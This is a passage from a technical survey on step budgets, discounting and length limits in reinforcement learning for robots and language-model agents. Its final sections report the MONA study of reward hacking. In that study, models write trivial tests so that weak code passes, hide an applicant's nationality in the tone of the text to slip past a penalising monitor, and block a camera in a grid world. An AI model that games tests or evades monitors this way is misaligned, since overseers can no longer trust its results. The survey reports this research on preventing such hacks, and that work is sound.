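Running the simulation past the deadline, as Pardo and colleagues did when they tested agents for up to a million steps, can reveal some of this harm. Even then, a fall in Hopper only ends the episode and deprives the agent of future reward. The simulator does not include repair costs or injury to bystanders, and other lasting damage affects the score only if the designer has modelled it.

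A discounted score gives little weight to late harm even when the simulator records it, just as it gives little weight to the rewards after the change of sign in Zhang and colleagues' tasks.

Resets also let an agent keep learning after a fatal mistake. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times before it learns to stay upright, but a real one may break on its first fall, so a high score in a simulator doesn't show that an agent could learn the same behaviour safely outside it. To test for irreversible harm, an experiment would have to continue without a reset after the agent's deadline and measure what the agent, or whoever takes over, can still achieve.

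## Fixed budgets without discounting in language-model training

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers who train such a model by reinforcement learning usually treat each answer as an episode. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model finishes its answer or reaches a token limit. *Turn-PPO* (2025) formally defines the problem as an MDP with a finite horizon H. Agents that use tools, such as a search engine, work in turns. The model writes a message, a tool returns a result, and the model reads it before writing again. For these agents, a step can be a whole turn, and the limit is often a number of turns or tool calls.

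The reward often comes once, at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agent's expected total reward is then its probability of answering correctly before the limit. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1, and researchers have rarely tried other values. The limit keeps the total reward finite without discounting.

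Discounting would also change which answers are best. Suppose a model can answer a question in 1,000 tokens with a 60% chance of being right, or in 8,000 tokens with a 90% chance. With γ = 1 and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the long answer is better. With γ = 0.9999 per token, the short answer is worth 0.54 and the long one 0.40. If the limit is 4,000 tokens, the short answer is better under either objective, because the long one would be cut off before it finished.

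Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient method. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. In the experiments on simulated robots, one reason for discounting was that a high γ made learned values unstable. That reason does not apply to GRPO, which has no critic and so does no bootstrapping.

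### Answers that reach the limit

In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other, and it could generate at most 20,480 tokens per answer. By default, an answer that reaches the limit gets the same penalty as a wrong one. The researchers argued that this can penalize sound reasoning just for being long, which makes the training signal noisy.

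They tried two remedies. Overlong filtering leaves unfinished answers out of the update. Soft overlong punishment adds a penalty that grows as an answer of n tokens approaches the limit:

$$\text{penalty}(n)=\begin{cases}0 & n\le 16{,}384\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-n}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<n\le 20{,}480.\end{cases}$$

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 0.5, a correct answer that ends exactly at the limit scores 0, and a short wrong answer scores −1.

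The researchers added their changes one at a time and tested the model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, with 32 attempts per problem. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Filtering raised this to 36%, an unrelated change raised it to 38%, and soft punishment raised it to 41%. Two further changes brought the score to 50%. Because each gain depends on the changes already in place, these figures do not show how much filtering or soft punishment would help alone.

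*VL Norm* (2025), in contrast, reports that neither remedy helped a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Filtering led to the longest answers, and soft punishment led to the shortest, which limited exploration. This comparison covers one task and comes from researchers proposing a rival method, but it shows that the benefit is not general.

Filtering can lengthen answers because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score −1, so the average is −0.5. A correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. An answer that filtering removes for reaching the length limit has no effect on the update, as if its advantage were 0. If the model is unlikely to find the correct answer, training therefore favours writing until the limit over finishing with a wrong answer.

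With the default penalty, the limit is a true deadline, because an answer that misses it counts as a failure. Soft punishment keeps the deadline and also penalizes answers that come close to it. Filtering treats the limit as an interruption, but without the bootstrapping that Pardo and colleagues used for their robots. The choice depends on how people will use the model. If the same limit will apply then, an unfinished answer is a real failure. If the developer imposed the limit only to save computation in training, the penalty may discourage reasoning that would later be useful.

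### The text as a clock

A language model reads everything written so far before it chooses the next token, so it can in principle work out how many tokens it has used without a separate clock. It can learn a fixed limit from experience, and the developer can state a varying limit in the prompt. One network then handles every budget, without a separate table of decisions for each number of steps left, although it is not guaranteed to learn the best decision for each.

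Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow an instruction to think for N tokens. They drew N at random between 100 and 4,000 for each question, and scored an answer of n tokens by

$$r=\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]-0.0003\,|N-n| .$$

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens thus reduces the reward by 0.3. After 700 training steps, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model for another 120 with N as a maximum. In this version, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 0.5 if it uses exactly N tokens, with the reward for correct answers falling gradually as they get longer. They avoided a hard cut-off because they wanted the training signal to distinguish small overruns from large ones.

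They compared their models with S1, a method that stops the reasoning when the budget runs out or inserts the word "Wait" to prolong it. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, their models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher on mathematics problems. They attribute this partly to S1 often cutting the reasoning off midway, whereas their models learned to fit it into the budget. The exact-length version scored about one point lower than a model trained under a limit of about 4,000 tokens but without stated budgets, and the maximum-length version did as well as that model.

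The average answer was within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics and 20–40% away from it on unfamiliar kinds of task. Because these figures are based on averages, answers that are too long can cancel out ones that are too short, and the error for a single answer may be larger.

At least one developer has adopted the method. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact-length reward and about 100 with the maximum-length reward, at budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

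### Agents that can see their remaining budget

A model trained this way is told its total budget at the start and has to keep count itself. A program that runs a tool-using agent can instead give the agent an updated count every turn. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this without any training in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. After each tool result, their Budget Tracker adds the number of calls used and the number left. They tested it on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

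Without the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro used an average of only about 14 of its 100 allowed searches and fewer than two of its 100 page visits per question. It stopped when it judged its answer good enough or got stuck.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp | Limit of 10 calls per tool | Limit of 100 calls per tool |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tracker | 10.3% | 12.6% |
| With the tracker | 12.8% | 14.6% |

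Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs. The tracker also included advice on how to allocate the budget and encouragement to use the remainder well, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of showing the agent its remaining budget.

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use such a clock. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing code that operates simulated apps. The text at every turn gave the total and remaining budget in turns, tokens or tool calls. They did not discount rewards, so any pressure to finish early came from the budget.

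Before training, the larger model completed only 37% of the tasks within a budget of 36 turns, and the smaller one 19%, even though both were told the budget. Training on task success alone improved the scores, but the agents still often exceeded the budget. Agents trained with the best budget-aware rewards completed more tasks in time, including at budgets they had not seen in training.

Lamb and colleagues also compared stopping each training episode at the budget with letting the agent continue but giving no reward for a late success. Both versions reward only success within the budget, so they set the same T-step objective. On average, the version that continued came within 3.3 percentage points of the best method at each budget, compared with 7.6 for the version that stopped. Lamb and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra experience. When one attempt at a task runs over budget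 and another succeeds in time, training can also discourage the actions the agent took after the budget ran out. However, letting episodes continue takes more computation.

A third version gave −1 for any overspending, so a failure within the budget scored higher than a success that exceeded it. Lamb and colleagues trace this rule to the developers of the Kimi K3 model. The rule generally kept agents within budget most reliably, but it trailed the best method by 6.0 points on average. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty may make agents hesitant near the limit, but did not test this.

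*CARE-PO* (2026) instead multiplies the value of a completed task by an efficiency factor, so any completed task scores higher than any failure, however few tool calls the failure used. It also measures tool use relative to an estimate of how many calls the task needs, so an extra call counts as a third of the budget on a three-call task but only a tenth on a ten-call task. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) gives correct answers a bonus that grows with the unused share of the budget. Like discounting, these rules favour short runs, but the designer can adjust how strongly they do so to suit the difficulty of the task.

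### How agents behave when the limit is tight

The clearest change that Lamb and colleagues measured was that budget-aware agents learned to make more tool calls per turn when they had fewer turns. Three versions of these agents made about 1.9 calls per turn with a limit of 10 turns and 1.5 to 1.6 with a limit of 32. An agent trained only on success made about one call per turn at every limit, although its prompt contained the same advice to group calls.

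This evidence is stronger than a developer's impression of a model's behavior, because Lamb and colleagues ran the same tasks under several limits and compared different rewards. But they trained each version only once per setting and counted only episodes that finished within budget. Their averages also cover whole episodes and so do not show whether an agent hurries in its last few turns.

An agent can know how many turns it has left without knowing how many it needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to give, at each step, a lower and an upper bound on the budget they would still need, and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. How well the models did at the tasks correlated only weakly with how well they made these estimates (about 0.35).

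The effect of a step limit also depends on its length. *DeskCraft* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.6 completed 17.0% of a set of desktop tasks within 25 steps, 34.3% within 100 and 35.7% within 181. It completed no more after step 200, although it had up to 300 steps. A limit of 25 steps would have roughly halved its score, while a limit of 100 would have lowered it only slightly. These figures come from counting when each success occurred during long runs. An agent that knew it had only 25 steps might have worked differently and completed more tasks.

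### Discounting across turns

A developer can discount by turn instead of by token, which weakens the effect considerably. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared γ = 0.95 with γ = 1 on AppWorld, with a limit of 50 turns. Its method reruns a task's automatic checks after every turn and rewards the agent for each additional check that passes, and again for completing the whole task. The researchers trained three models and repeated each setting three times.

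| Model size | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 | Tasks completed, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion parameters | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion parameters | 65.1% | 78.7% |

Ma and colleagues explain the loss as a "length tax". Each extra turn an agent takes before its remaining rewards reduces the value of those rewards by 5% as seen from every earlier turn, whether the extra turn was wasted or necessary. They checked this in groups where every attempt at a task had succeeded. With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt got the most credit per turn in 92–94% of the groups, compared with 5–16% when they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1.

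Agents trained with discounting took fewer turns and failed more often. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model took 24.1 turns on average instead of 31.2, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. On easy tasks, its success rate fell from 95.2% to 88.6%. Ma and colleagues state that success on easy tasks hardly changed, which is true of the smallest model but not of this one.

The results are strong evidence against γ = 0.95 for tasks of this length, but they are less informative about values closer to 1. At γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 turns, shorter than the average run on a hard task. For a limit of 50 turns, the rule γ = 1 − 1/T, from the bounds on fictitious discounting, would give 0.98, which Ma and colleagues did not test. They also discounted only one of the two parts of their training signal. The other compared undiscounted totals, so the agents in effect trained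 on a mixture of objectives.

GiGPO, a rival method that normally uses γ = 0.95, showed a similar pattern. Removing the discount raised its success rate from 69.8% to 75.3% at 9 billion parameters and from 57.0% to 74.4% at 35 billion, but made almost no difference at 4 billion. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* suggests setting γ below 1 as a simple way to shorten answers, but the AppWorld results show that discounting also discourages the extra turns that hard tasks need.

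### A deliberately short horizon

For safety, some researchers want the agent to ignore later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designer would reject. Some reward hacks take several steps, with an early action that earns nothing by itself but makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the early action with that later reward. An agent that learns only from the immediate reward of each action has no incentive to take the early action for the sake of the later reward.

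MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, therefore trains each action on the next reward alone, which is the same as setting T = 1 or γ = 0. To supply foresight, an overseer adds an approval score for how useful the action seems likely to be later:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a)=r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a),$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval. The approval plays the part of a terminal value. The overseer must base it on judgement, without observing what the action leads to. If the agent learned the value from outcomes, as in bootstrapping, the later rewards would influence its actions again.

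Farquhar and colleagues built three environments to test this, two of them with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. The model also earned reward for writing correct tests, regardless of how much of the task they covered. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved such problems too well to leave room for learning. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Under MONA, it earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. This pattern held across ten training runs of each method.

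In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from that text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone instead, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, it reached about the best score possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

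The third environment was a grid in which an agent received a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. With good approval scores, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box, as intended. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without the hack.

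The source of the approval also matters. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the copy's success determined the approval for the rewritten application. The model again learned to hide nationality in the text, even though it looked only one step ahead.

Both methods used the same rewards in the main experiments, so the comparison isolates the effect of the horizon. But Farquhar and colleagues designed the environments to make these hacks possible, and the language-model environments had only two steps. The results show that the method can work, but they don't measure how often it would help in ordinary use.

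MONA's short horizon has drawbacks. An agent cannot learn a plan from the plan's good results if the overseer does not see the point of the early steps. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 match, when the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a mistake. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that stores the expected test results. If a step is long enough, an agent can do serious harm within it. In January 2025, the researchers advised developers to rely on better monitoring for current systems and to keep MONA for cases where they could not trust that monitoring.

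They also describe a compromise in which the agent looks a few steps ahead before the approval takes over. Unlike discounting, this gives rewards beyond those steps no direct weight, however large they are. Those rewards still have some indirect influence, because the agent's first action depends on what it will do next, and its later actions respond to rewards beyond the first action's horizon.
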